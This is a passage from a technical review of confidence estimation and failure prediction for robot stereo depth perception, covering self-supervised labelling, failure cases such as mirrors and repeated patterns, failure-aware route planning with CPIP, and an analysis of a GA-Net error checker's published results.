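The automatic labels gave better results in every comparison, though only by 1 to 2% with SGM. A simple untrained check, which compares the depth maps computed for the left and right images, scored 2.81 with SGM and 7.60 with SPS, outperforming both GCP models with SPS.

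The advantage came from training on more sequences. When Mostegel and colleagues made automatic labels from only the eight sequences that the laser-trained models had used, the scores were about 10% worse than with all 195, which cancelled the gain. Laser labels are better per scene, but automatic labels take so little effort to make that a developer can use far more scenes.

Automatic labels can also come from the place where the system will work. On the fountain, models trained on automatic labels from three image pairs beat models trained on accurate reference data from indoor scenes. The test images showed the same fountain, so this result applies to tuning a model to one place.

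### Labels from six simple measures

*Learning confidence measures in the wild* (Tosi, Poggi and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to label pixels without image sequences or static scenes. It uses six hand-made confidence measures, computed from a single stereo pair and the matcher's internal scores. Two of them compare the best match with the runner-up. The others check whether the left and right depth maps agree, whether a pixel's shift equals the median around it, whether two pixels claim the same match, and whether the pixel is too close to the left edge for the other camera to see it. A pixel becomes a positive example if it scores as reliable on all six measures and a negative one if it scores as doubtful on all six.

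As written, this rule allows negative labels only in the strip at the left edge, because the edge measure rates all other pixels as reliable. The software may use fewer measures for negative labels, but Tosi and colleagues describe no such exception.

They also tested the self-contradiction labels again, with Mostegel and colleagues' published code and three matchers of their own choice, on the usual eight KITTI sequences:

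| Matcher | Matcher's error rate on KITTI | Accuracy of self-contradiction labels | Accuracy of six-measure labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block matching | 38.6% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| MC-CNN | 16.9% | 85.4% | 97.0% |
| SGM | 9.1% | 81.3% | 88.6% |

The 81.3% for SGM is far below the 97.3% in the original paper. The two groups used different implementations of SGM and different sets of sequences, but neither difference clearly explains so large a gap.

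In both columns, accuracy falls as the matcher improves. With SGM, calling every pixel correct would be right about 91% of the time across the dataset, more often than either set of labels. The comparison is rough, because the labels cover only selected pixels, which may include a larger share of matching errors than the full dataset. Separate accuracies for positive and negative labels would show how much the labels add, but Tosi and colleagues give only the combined figure.

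The six-measure labels covered only about a tenth of the pixels, against a fifth to a third for self-contradiction labels, but they trained better models in 25 of the 27 combinations of three confidence models, three matchers and three datasets. They did better than ground truth in six, all with CCNN, a neural network that judges each pixel from the surrounding patch of the depth map. Self-contradiction labels never did better than ground truth in these tests. This agrees with Mostegel and colleagues' own test on eight sequences, because Tosi and colleagues gave all the methods the same few scenes.

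### A confidence model that keeps learning on the road

The six measures need the matcher's internal scores, which many commercial stereo cameras and phones do not provide. Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *Self-adapting confidence estimation for stereo*, therefore built labels from only the two images and the finished depth map. They used three tests:

- **Reprojection:** shifting the right image by the estimated amounts should make it look more like the left image than it did before.
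- **Agreement:** more than half of the surrounding pixels should have the same shift, to within a pixel.
- **Uniqueness:** no other pixel should match the same place in the right image.

Each test gives a positive label p and a negative label q, both either 0 or 1. For a model that outputs a confidence o between 0 and 1, the training loss for a pixel is:

−[(product of the chosen p) × log o + (product of the chosen q) × log(1 − o)]

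In the version that transferred best to new scenes, pixels that pass all three tests are positive examples, and only pixels that fail reprojection are negative examples. Both products are zero for a pixel that passes reprojection but fails uniqueness, so the model learns nothing from it.

Poggi and colleagues found that the trained networks outperformed the tests that supplied their labels. With one matcher, ranking pixels by reprojection alone gave an area under the error curve of 0.210, and a network trained only on that test reduced it to 0.080. The researchers call this robustness to label errors surprising. A likely reason is that many of the errors are random and partly cancel out over a large training set, though systematic errors would not.

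The labels come only from the camera's normal output, so training can continue during a drive. Poggi and colleagues tested this on 6,905 consecutive stereo pairs from another driving dataset, using models first trained on KITTI. They scored each prediction before using that frame for training. Lower scores are better, and the last column shows the score of a perfect ranking.

| Matcher | Trained on ground truth | Self-contradiction labels | Poggi and colleagues, fixed | Poggi and colleagues, still learning | Perfect |
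|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| MADNet | 0.116 | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.021 |
| GANet | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

Learning on the road improved the model with all three matchers, and with GANet, the most accurate of them, it beat the model trained on ground truth. However, learning on the road reduced the speed from 50 images a second to 11. With MADNet, even the best model's ranking was far from perfect.

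### Errors that repeat across views

Mostegel and colleagues acknowledge that a depth can be consistent and still wrong. A wider change of viewpoint exposes such an error only if the false depth moves when the camera does. For example, the highlight on a curved car door slides across the metal as the camera passes, so depth maps from different angles contradict each other. Raising the minimum viewpoint change above 10 degrees removes more of these errors from the positive labels, but leaves fewer labels.

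A flat mirror, by contrast, produces a false depth that is consistent across views. *Reflect3r* (2025) relies on the fact that a flat mirror acts like a second camera on the other side of the glass, so the reflection obeys ordinary stereo geometry. *Eye2Eye* (2025) explains that the shift between the left and right images depends on the distance of the reflected object, not the distance of the surface. If a mirror is 2 metres away and a lamp stands 3 metres in front of it, the matcher places the lamp at 5 metres. Every view puts the lamp at the same point, 3 metres behind the glass, however wide the angle between the views. The depth maps would contradict each other only if a camera measured something else there, such as dirt on the glass or objects in the next room.

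According to *Fill My Mirror* (2026), mirrors often cause either duplicated geometry or inconsistent predictions in 3D reconstruction. The inconsistent predictions would produce negative labels, but the duplicated geometry would pass as real.

Repeated patterns can also survive a wide angle. Take a wall with identical stripes every 0.1 metres, 10 metres from two cameras that are 0.5 metres apart. If the matcher pairs each stripe with its neighbour, the reported depth is:

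true depth × camera separation / (camera separation − stripe spacing) = 10 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 12.5 m

If the cameras move 3 metres sideways, parallel to the wall, the direction to the false surface changes by more than 13 degrees. The wall is still 10 metres away, so the same slip gives 12.5 metres again, and the depths from the two views agree. Driving towards the wall exposes the error, because at 6 metres from the wall the false surface is at 7.5 metres, which is 1.5 metres behind the real wall instead of 2.5. A second pair of cameras 0.3 metres apart would expose it without any movement, because the same slip would then give 15 metres.

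Neither of the other two papers tests these surfaces separately, but judging by their rules, their labelling methods would treat them differently. Poggi and colleagues' tests would label the matches on the striped wall correct, because the shifted image fits, the neighbours agree and each match is unique. Tosi and colleagues' measures would probably not, because another stripe matches just as well as the chosen one. The mirror could pass all three methods.

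Nearby viewpoints make the problem much worse. *Sharper Frames, Worse Rooms* (2026) tested neural networks that reconstruct rooms from photographs. The score for agreement between views rose with the true error in all nine recordings, with an average rank correlation of 0.53. Failed reconstructions scored 41% higher than valid ones from the same recordings. This happened because the views were clustered. Views taken close together show the same surfaces from similar angles, so their depths agree whether or not they are right.

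### Comparing stereo with a different kind of model

Much recent work uses consistency to train the matcher itself. In *SAda-Net*, Hirner and Fraundorfer (2024) trained a matcher for satellite images on the points where its own left and right depth maps agreed, and updated these points after every round of training. Some of the points were wrong, but they found that this did not affect overall accuracy. *Consistency-aware Self-Training for Iterative-based Stereo Matching* (2025) gives less weight to doubtful labels, but reports that the original model's abilities still limit the retrained one.

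Agreement between copies of a model has a similar weakness. *Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) uses the disagreement within an ensemble of stereo networks to train another network, which predicts confidence from a single frame of surgical video. This second network is a checker in the full sense because it needs only the raw image at run time. But the copies share a design and training data, so an error they all make would be labelled as high confidence.

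*Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (2026) instead compares a single-image depth network with another of a different design. The first network learns to predict where the two will disagree. The scale of its predicted uncertainty is then corrected, because the published uncertainties were off by factors between 0.6 and 6. However, both networks learned depth by reconstructing images, and a reflection reconstructs best at the depth of the reflected object, so they could make the same mistake on a mirror.

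Disagreement between views can still reveal errors that copies of a network share. *UfM* (2026) adds this disagreement to other measures of uncertainty for depth networks. The combination detects errors to which those measures assign low uncertainty, but it also marks some accurate depths as uncertain.

A network that estimates depth from one image relies on learned visual cues, so it may still work where stereo matching fails. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching*, check each stereo depth against the output of such a network, Depth Anything V2. For each pair of neighbouring pixels, they test whether the two depth estimates agree on which pixel is nearer and on whether depth jumps between the pixels. A pixel's confidence is the share of its neighbours in an 11 × 11 window for which the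 estimates agree.

This rule has no trained parameters of its own, but it ranked errors better than Poggi and colleagues' model in all twelve combinations of matcher and dataset. It also beat SEDNet, a model trained on ground truth, in five of them. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to areas that only one camera can see, where matchers trained without ground truth give wrong but consistent depths. Their own matcher shares its image encoder with Depth Anything V2, so for that matcher the two sources are not fully independent.

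Developers of large stereo networks now filter automatic training labels in similar ways. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) compares the surface directions estimated by stereo with those from a single-image network, over 1.4 million image pairs. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) supplements the usual left-right check with a filter that discards sudden jumps in depth where the image has no visible edge, a mistake that learned matchers make on blank surfaces.

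These filters compare local shape, so they would probably miss the error on the striped wall. The false surface is 2.5 metres too far away, but it is as flat as the real wall and faces the same way, and any jump in depth would be at its borders.

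## Planning routes around predicted failures

A stereo matcher that places a striped wall 2.5 metres too far away causes a crash only if the robot drives towards the wall. A robot that chooses its own route needs to predict whether it will get through, which depends on more than the errors in its depth estimates. Rabiee and colleagues built a planner for this purpose, called competence-aware path planning via introspective perception (CPIP). The forest drone made an emergency manoeuvre after an alarm, while CPIP tries to choose routes on which the robot will not fail.

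### Two models, because real failures are rare

Rabiee and colleagues considered it unworkable to train a single network to predict navigation failures from camera images, because robots seldom fail badly enough to provide many examples. A robot may record thousands of wrong depth estimates in an afternoon but crash only a few times. A large network trained on a few crashes would probably memorise what the crash sites looked like.

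They therefore split the prediction into two steps:

p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | φ) p(φ | z) dφ

Here z is the image, f is a type of navigation failure, and φ represents the image features associated with perception errors. The second factor, p(φ | z), comes from a depth checker like IVOA's, trained beforehand on labels from a depth camera. It estimates the error probability of each 70 × 70 pixel patch and passes on those above 0.5. The first factor, p(f | φ), comes from the smaller task of learning which of these patches lead to navigation failures.

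The second model distinguishes two types of failure. After a catastrophic failure, such as a collision, the robot cannot finish its task even with help. After a non-catastrophic one, such as stopping in front of a phantom obstacle, it can continue once a person or a supervising sensor intervenes. To make the training labels, a human operator signalled each failure during the drives, and the software gave that failure's label to every doubtful patch from a fixed period before the signal. This also labels some patches that did not contribute to the failure, such as a reflection that the robot passed shortly before hitting a box.

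The model has two networks. The first receives all the doubtful patches of an image at once, in their original positions on a blank background, so it can learn that a doubtful patch straight ahead matters more than one off to the side. The second judges each patch separately. CPIP accepts a predicted failure only if the second network also finds at least one patch that could cause it.

To test the split, Rabiee and colleagues trained a single network on whole images from the same simulated drives. It did about as well as CPIP in the training environment but much worse in a new one. However, CPIP also had the depth camera's labels, which the single network did not. A network that learned to predict depth errors first and navigation failures afterwards might have narrowed the gap.

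### A map with failure probabilities

CPIP's map is a graph whose nodes are locations and whose edges are the stretches of route between them. Each edge has an expected travel time and a probability of failure. The planner looks for the route with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of recovering from failures.

In a new environment, every edge starts with the same small failure probability. After each pass, CPIP updates it in log-odds form. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and negative for anything less likely. The update is:

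new log-odds = log-odds of the latest prediction + old log-odds − log-odds of the starting value

The last term is there because the prediction already includes the starting value, which would otherwise count again on every pass.

Suppose the starting value is 0.05 and the model predicts a failure probability of 0.3 on each pass through a corridor. The log-odds (natural log) are −2.94 for the starting value and −0.85 for the prediction. After one pass, the result is −0.85 − 2.94 + 2.94 = −0.85, a probability of 0.30. After two, it is −0.85 − 0.85 + 2.94 = 1.25, a probability of 0.78, even though the robot has not failed on either pass.

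This can change the route. Suppose the corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 95, and the robot needs 100 seconds to recover from a failure before continuing. The robot has not used the detour, so the failure probability there is still 0.05.

| Passes through the corridor | Failure probability | Expected time, corridor | Expected time, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 65 s | 100 s |
| 1 | 0.30 | 90 s | 100 s |
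| 2 | 0.78 | 138 s | 100 s |

After the second pass, the robot switches to the detour. This is reasonable if the two passes are independent evidence, for example if one was in the morning and the other at night. But the update gives the same result if the robot returns ten minutes later with the same low sun on the same floor. In that case the second prediction only repeats the first, so the probability should stay near 0.30 and the robot should keep using the corridor.

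If the corridor were the only way through, a third pass in the same glare would raise the probability of failure to 0.97. The update also treats a reported failure as a fixed probability, but the paper does not give its value. If that value were 0.9, one real failure in a corridor with no earlier warnings would raise the probability only to 0.90, which is less than three warnings about the same glare would raise it.

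Robots that map which parts of a space are occupied use the same kind of update. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) describes a related problem in which treating neighbouring cells as independent makes the map inconsistent.

False alarms are also hard to correct. Rabiee and colleagues describe two triggers for an update, a reported failure and a predicted failure, so driving the route without trouble on a cloudy day would not lower the estimated probability of failure. The robot would also seldom drive that route again, because it now takes the detour.

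### What the tests compared

Rabiee and colleagues tested CPIP in a simulated city and on a Husky, a wheeled robot, indoors. The Husky drove in a 60-square-metre maze and covered more than 1.5 kilometres on a whole floor of a building. All the test environments differed from the training environments.

The paper compares CPIP with a planner it calls the frequentist approach, which counts how often the robot has failed on each edge. The table shows how many failures remained with each planner, calculated from the numbers and percentages of failures avoided.

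| Test | Tasks | Failures to avoid | Left with the frequentist planner | Left with CPIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Building floor | 20 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulation | 100 | 78 | 17 | 3 |

The paper claims that CPIP reduces navigation failures by more than 80%. The baseline is the frequentist planner, not an ordinary planner that ignores failures. The claim fits the simulation, where CPIP failed 3 times and the frequentist planner 17 times, a reduction of 82%. CPIP also failed less often on the robot, but that comparison is based on only eight failures of the frequentist planner.

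The frequentist planner has to fail on an edge before it can learn to avoid it, so most of its failures should come early. Over months in the same building, it would catch up with CPIP. CPIP's advantage is therefore greatest in the first days at a new site. The tests mostly measure that period, since each has at most 100 tasks.

CPIP did this without long detours. It took about as long as a planner that knew the true failure probabilities, between 2% less and 4% more on average, on tasks that both completed. The frequentist planner took 22% longer in the maze because it got stuck behind phantom obstacles. On the building floor the two were almost equal, which Rabiee and colleagues attribute to nothing there causing non-catastrophic failures.

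In a separate simulation test, the robot drove every edge 50 times, and CPIP correctly predicted more than 70% of the failures of each type. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from those in the training data.

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) approaches such cases without failure labels. It trains a network to fill in a missing piece of an image from its surroundings. If the network does this badly, the piece is probably unlike the training data, and the planner rejects paths that cross it. In a simulated lunar landscape, this greatly reduced collisions with astronauts and equipment that the perception model had never encountered. But unfamiliar data is not always dangerous, so the planner may also avoid a harmless new doormat that a model trained on failures could learn to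 ignore.

### Predicting from past drives through the same place

Self-driving cars often repeat the same routes, so a record of past mistakes at each place can also be useful. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, kept such records for pedestrian detectors on a route through Milton Keynes, England, which they drove eight times over six months, for a total of 60 kilometres. They labelled detections as right or wrong by comparing them with the output of a second detector that used laser data, so they needed no human annotation.

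For each place, the software counts k correct detections out of n and represents the detector's success rate there by a beta distribution, Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). With 8 correct out of 10, this is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The detector counts as failing if its success rate is below a threshold such as 0.6. Beta(9, 3) gives this a 12% probability, so the car drives itself. A developer can make the car more cautious by setting a higher penalty for driving with a failing detector than for handing over control needlessly.

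At a place the car has never visited, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), under which all success rates are equally likely. The probability of a rate below 0.6 is then 60%, so with equal costs the car hands control to the driver. It would do the same at every new place, whether an empty road or a crowded crossing. CPIP also gives all unvisited edges the same value, but that value is low, so its robot will set off along them. Once the new stretch is in the camera's view, CPIP can predict failures from how the stretch looks, which is impossible from a record of past drives.

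The record has the advantage in familiar places. One bicycle rack on the route repeatedly caused phantom pedestrians, and the car could learn to expect them there without knowing what a bicycle rack looks like. Because the simplest version needs only the location, it can also mark difficult stretches before the drive starts. Advance warning matters because a driver can need up to 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 to stabilise the car, according to research that Gurău and colleagues cite.

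A second version counts only past images that resemble the current one, so that a drive at night does not affect the estimate for a sunny afternoon. CPIP stores one probability per edge for all lighting conditions, so it would benefit from a similar rule. But both versions still count images of the same place taken moments apart as separate evidence.

The gains were modest. With a threshold of 0.6, equal costs and the older of the two detectors, the second version let the car drive itself on 41% of the images. The detector made at least one mistake on 30% of these, compared with 43% of all images. With the newer detector, these rates were 43% and 51%. Gurău and colleagues suspect that the newer detector appeared to fail more often because it found pedestrians the laser detector had missed. The predictions also fluctuated so much that, in one setting with the newer detector, the car switched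 between driving itself and handing over about once per metre, far too often for a human driver to follow.

### What intervention labels add

CPIP's second model learns from intervention labels, which mark the moments when a person or a safety system had to step in. These labels can capture failures that the stereo algorithm and the depth camera have in common. For example, if both miss a glass door and the robot drives into it, the operator still signals the collision.

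Intervention labels also cover failures that involve no perception error. A driveway is flat, clear ground, so a stereo algorithm and a depth camera would rightly agree on it, but a delivery robot should not turn into it. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a sidewalk robot on intervention labels. A person followed the robot and took over when it hit something or drove into a street or driveway, or was about to. A network learned to predict from the camera image and the planned steering whether the person would take over, and the robot chose the steering with the lowest predicted risk of a takeover. On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between interventions, compared with 13.4 metres for a network trained to imitate human driving.

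Kahn and colleagues predicted failures directly from images, which Rabiee and colleagues had considered unworkable. They recorded 1,926 interventions over 17.4 kilometres, about one every 9 metres, because a slow robot with a person beside it can fail often without doing much damage. The argument for splitting the problem therefore depends on failures being rare or damaging. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that constant supervision is tedious and costly.

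Carmakers already collect such data during test drives. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State* (2022) used 14 hours of automated driving recorded by BMW to predict when the system would disengage. Its predictions were more than 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on 20% of uneventful stretches.

An intervention label records a person's judgement, so its timing varies. *MILE* (2025) models people as intervening when they predict that the robot may fail, so some labels mark failures that would never have happened. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. Similarly, the eight people supervising simulated robots in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in when progress stalled. Such labels probably cover phantom obstacles, which stop the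 robot, better than missed obstacles that it happens to drive past, whereas a depth camera would label both.

CPIP uses both kinds of label, but its processing order limits what it can learn from interventions. The second model receives only patches that the depth checker flags as doubtful. If shared misses have trained the checker to classify glass doors as safe, it passes on no patches of the door. The operator's signal still raises the failure probability of that one edge, and the robot may avoid it from then on, but the second model learns nothing about glass that would help at the next door.

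## A neural depth estimator and a checker trained on the same images

IVOA's checker monitored stereo algorithms that follow fixed geometric rules. Most depth estimators in current research are neural networks, and a checker for one may learn from the same images as the network itself, so the two could fail on the same things. Rabiee and Biswas tested such a case in a 2023 paper.

The depth estimator was GA-Net, a stereo network that Poggi and colleagues also used in their tests. The data came from AirSim, a simulator that renders realistic camera images and gives the true distance of every pixel in the left image. Rabiee and Biswas trained GA-Net and the checker on the same subset of recordings from a simulated city. They used the remaining recordings, which cover new routes in the same weather, as familiar test data. For unfamiliar data, they used a simulated neighbourhood that neither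 network had trained on. They counted a pixel as a failure if the estimated depth was off by more than 1 metre.

The simulator supplies true depths, so the labels in this experiment could not contain shared misses. If the checker missed a failure, the cause was its training or its input, not a wrong label.

### Getting uncertainty from GA-Net itself

Rabiee and Biswas compared the checker with dropout sampling and with an ensemble, both built from GA-Net. Dropout used three passes through one network, and the ensemble used three networks. In both cases, the software adds the variance of the three depth estimates to a fixed variance s², which is the same for every pixel:

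σ² = s² + variance of the three estimates

It then assumes that the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and calculates the probability that it exceeds 1 metre:

p(failure) = 1 − erf(1 / (√2 σ))

Here erf is the error function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a given distance of its centre. Suppose s is 1 metre. If the three estimates are 20, 21 and 22 metres, the variance is 0.67 and the failure probability is 44%. If all three are 20 metres, the probability is 32%, even if the true distance is 25 metres, because the method measures only disagreement among the estimates.

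Rabiee and Biswas chose the value of s that best fitted the training data, a step that requires true depths. They also tested both methods without this tuning to find out whether a developer could add them as they are to a finished network.

### The two results tables

On familiar data, from new routes through the same city, the scores were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Negative log-likelihood |
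|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.872 |
| Ensemble | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.818 |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.62 | −0.619 |
| Dropout | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.785 |
| Dropout, untuned | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.619 |

On unfamiliar data, from the simulated neighbourhood, they were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
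| Checker | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | −0.806 |
| Three checkers, averaged | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.64 | −0.808 |
| Ensemble | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.72 | −0.770 |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.529 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.67 | −0.750 |
| Dropout, untuned | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.529 |

The last column is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a method gave to what happened. Lower is better. The checker beat the ensemble on this measure in both tests, which Rabiee and Biswas attribute to its being trained specifically to predict the error distribution. The ensemble had the higher F1 in both. Rabiee and Biswas do not explain the column's scale, and the negative log-likelihood of a yes-or-no prediction cannot be below zero, so only the order of the methods is informative.

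### How many failures the checker caught

The checker's recall of 0.87 appears to be the average of its recall on failures and its recall on correct pixels, not the share of failures it caught. According to the paper, untuned dropout predicted almost no failures, so its recall on failures should be close to 0, but the table gives 0.50. A method that never predicts a failure finds none of the failures and all of the correct pixels, which averages to 0.50.

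On this reading, the F1 of untuned dropout also shows how common failures were. They made up about 2.5% of the pixels in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood. The separate scores for failures then follow from the averages:

| Method | Failures caught, familiar | Warnings justified, familiar | Failures caught, unfamiliar | Warnings justified, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 80% | 27% | 74% | 25% |
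| Ensemble | 74% | 34% | 72% | 36% |
| Dropout | 67% | 19% | 72% | 28% |

These figures are calculated from the published tables; Rabiee and Biswas do not report them. For each method, two of the three published averages are enough to calculate the two unknowns, and the third agrees with the result to within 0.001, so this reading of the tables is almost certainly right.

Only about one in four of the checker's warnings was justified. Its false alarm rate on correct pixels was 5.4% in the city and 11.3% in the neighbourhood, while the ensemble's rate rose less, from 3.8% to 6.3%. The checker also missed more failures, 51 per 10,000 pixels in the city and 121 in the neighbourhood, partly because failures were more common there.

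Whether the checker or the ensemble is better depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. At the reported settings, the checker is better in the city if a missed failure is at least about 12 times as bad, and in the neighbourhood if it is at least about 37 times as bad. A different warning threshold could change both numbers, and the paper reports only one setting per method.

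The paper's tables do not support its claim that failure prediction became less accurate for all methods on unfamiliar data. Dropout's precision, recall and F1 all rose, and the ensemble's precision and F1 rose slightly. These scores rose partly because failures were more common, so more of the warnings were correct. Among the tuned methods, only the checker got worse on all three scores, although it still caught failures about as well as the ensemble.

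Without tuning, the ensemble caught about 15% of the failures in the city and almost none in the neighbourhood. An ensemble therefore still needs labels, but only to set a single number.

### Computing time

The checker took 16.7 milliseconds per image and the ensemble took 244.9, so the checker was 14.7 times faster, although Rabiee and Biswas say more than 15. The checker also used 17 megabytes of memory, compared with 222 for the ensemble.

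The comparison favours the checker because the ensemble's time appears to include the depth estimates and the checker's does not. A robot with a checker still has to run GA-Net once, which takes about 82 milliseconds, a third of the ensemble's time. Together, GA-Net and the checker take about 98 milliseconds, which is 2.5 times faster than the ensemble. Counting only the time added to a single run of GA-Net, the checker is about ten times faster.

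### Noise in the image and gaps in the training

Rabiee and Biswas discuss the worry that the checker could make the same errors as the component, since both are learned models with the same input. They answer it by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy or incomplete data. For example, a depth network's estimate for a part of the scene in deep shadow stays uncertain however much the network has trained. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which may rest on wrong assumptions or may not have been trained on anything like the current input. An example is a network that labels the parts of an image and has trained only on outdoor scenes, but now has to process an indoor one. More training data can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

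They argue that the checker's task is to estimate the component's aleatoric uncertainty. If an image is too dark to estimate depth from, the component fails, but the checker only has to recognise that the image is dark, which is easier to learn.

This is convincing for darkness, glare and blur, which look much the same whatever objects are in the scene. It also fits the examples Rabiee and Biswas show, where the checker correctly predicted errors on foliage, poles, traffic lights and the edges of cars. A pixel on the edge of a car can cover both the car and the street behind it, so no single depth is right for it. This happens in any city, so a checker that has learned to predict errors at edges can do so in new places.

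The answer does not cover unfamiliar content. Suppose the neighbourhood has wire fences and the city has none. A daylight photograph of a fence may contain enough detail for a network trained on fences to measure its distance, but GA-Net might match the wrong wires and place the fence too far away. A checker that looks for missing information would not catch this error, because the image isn't missing any. The checker also hasn't learned that GA-Net fails on fences, because its own training images contained none. Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the checker is prone to errors on data unlike its training data.

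Missing information can also be hard to recognise. Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, point out that a corridor, its reflection in a mirror and its picture on a screen can look identical. In their simulated scenes, the three match exactly in the first view, and a classifier given only that view did no better than chance. Real photographs usually contain clues, such as a frame around the mirror. *PromptStereo* (2026) describes a stereo network that gives reasonable depths even on large mirrors, while FoundationStereo, another recent network, still does poorly on reflective and transparent surfaces. Some of FoundationStereo's errors on these surfaces are therefore epistemic, because a different network can avoid them.

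The answer also describes the checker's task too narrowly. In the general theory, the checker learns the distribution of the component's errors, whatever their source. Rabiee and Biswas give stereo matching on textureless objects as an example of epistemic uncertainty, yet their checker for JPP-C correctly predicted a failure on a plain wall because it had trained on labelled failures of that kind. A checker can therefore learn to predict failures caused by gaps in the component's training or design, if its own training data include such failures.

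In the GA-Net experiment, this was impossible for anything that appeared only in the neighbourhood, because both networks had trained on the same images. The method is meant to solve this problem by having robots collect labels wherever they work. Rabiee and Biswas could have tested whether this works by training the checker further on recordings from part of the neighbourhood and evaluating it on the rest, but they report no such experiment.

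### What the experiment leaves open

The main gap is that Rabiee and Biswas do not sort the failures by cause, so there is no figure for how often the checker misses failures caused by unfamiliar content. The 74% in the neighbourhood covers all failures. If 90% of them come from edges, foliage and other causes that are also common in the city, and the checker catches 80% of these, it would have to catch only about 20% of the rest to reach 74% overall. It would also reach 74% by catching 74% of both kinds. Sorting a sample of the missed failures by hand would have distinguished between these cases. Uncertainty estimates cannot do this sorting, since they predict where a model is likely to be wrong but not why, as *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) notes.

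The neighbourhood is also only mildly unfamiliar, because it uses the same simulator and simulated cameras as the city. The test therefore does not show how well the checker would work on images from a real street.

The results are not broken down by distance, either. Depth errors grow with the square of the distance, so a matching mistake that shifts a wall at 10 metres by 10 centimetres shifts one at 40 metres by 1.6 metres, and only the second error counts as a failure. A checker could therefore score well partly by learning what distant objects look like, although a robot most needs warnings about nearby ones.

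Rabiee and Biswas trained three checkers to test whether an ensemble could estimate the checker's own uncertainty on unfamiliar data, but they only averaged the three predictions. The average caught 79% of the failures instead of 74%, though it gave more false alarms. They do not report how often the three checkers disagreed, which might have shown which data was unfamiliar to the checkers.

Finally, the checker was trained on the same images as GA-Net. A network usually makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, so the checker may have learned from errors that are smaller and rarer than those it has to predict. Keser and Knoll avoided this by training their predictor of missed objects on images that the detector had not trained on.

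### Failure prediction for newer depth networks

Depth networks have become much better since GA-Net, but even the best still make mistakes, so *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) combines Depth Anything V2 with five ways of estimating uncertainty.

Karim and colleagues trained a failure predictor for twelve recent networks that estimate depth from one image. They used photographs of printed sheets, posters and screens, where a network may report the depth of the pictured scene instead of the flat surface. They counted a network as fooled if its typical error was larger inside the marked picture than outside it, which happened on 33.4% of the images on average. The predictor used measurements such as the texture of the region, the network's confidence and how well a second camera's image fitted the depth estimate, rather than raw input alone.

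They scored it by AUROC, the measure that Keser and Knoll used:

| What the predictor had not seen in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| the network | 0.89 |
| the network and the images | 0.87 |
| the network and the scenes | 0.86 |
| the scenes, scored within one kind of picture | about 0.70 |

The predictor worked on networks it had not trained on, which suggests that the same pictures tend to fool different networks. The last row shows that part of the high scores came from learning which kinds of picture fool networks most often. Predicting which of two posters would fool a network was much harder. Disagreement among the twelve networks was an even weaker signal, scoring 0.62 for printed sheets and 0.60 for posters.

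In another test, Karim and colleagues trained a small predictor on the internal features of Depth Anything V2, leaving out one category of screen images. When they kept the 70% of cases in which it was most confident, the failure rate fell from 35.0% to 18.7%. Out of 100 cases, the 30 rejected included about 22 failures and the 70 accepted included about 13, so the predictor missed more than a third of the failures. These tests hold out networks, images and scenes, but not a whole kind of illusion. Like the GA-Net experiment, they therefore do not show how well a predictor detects failures whose cause is missing from its training data.

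Some newer stereo networks can rank their own errors well without a separate checker. *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) uses a generative model that can produce many possible depth maps for the same pair of images. The researchers sampled ten maps for each of 100 test scenes and measured how much the maps differed at each pixel. Keeping only the half of the pixels where they differed least reduced the average matching error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels. A perfect ranking would have reduced it to 0.005.

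A robot that slows down above a fixed failure probability needs predicted errors of the right size, not just a good ranking of them. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven networks that reconstruct a scene from several images and give a confidence for each pixel. On 13 datasets, the confidence ranked errors fairly well, but in the median case the errors were 2.4 times as large as it implied. The gap was widest where the networks were most confident. Deng and colleagues also tested Marigold, a generative depth network, by taking ten samples per image. Ranges that should have contained 90% of the true values contained only 17% to 41%.

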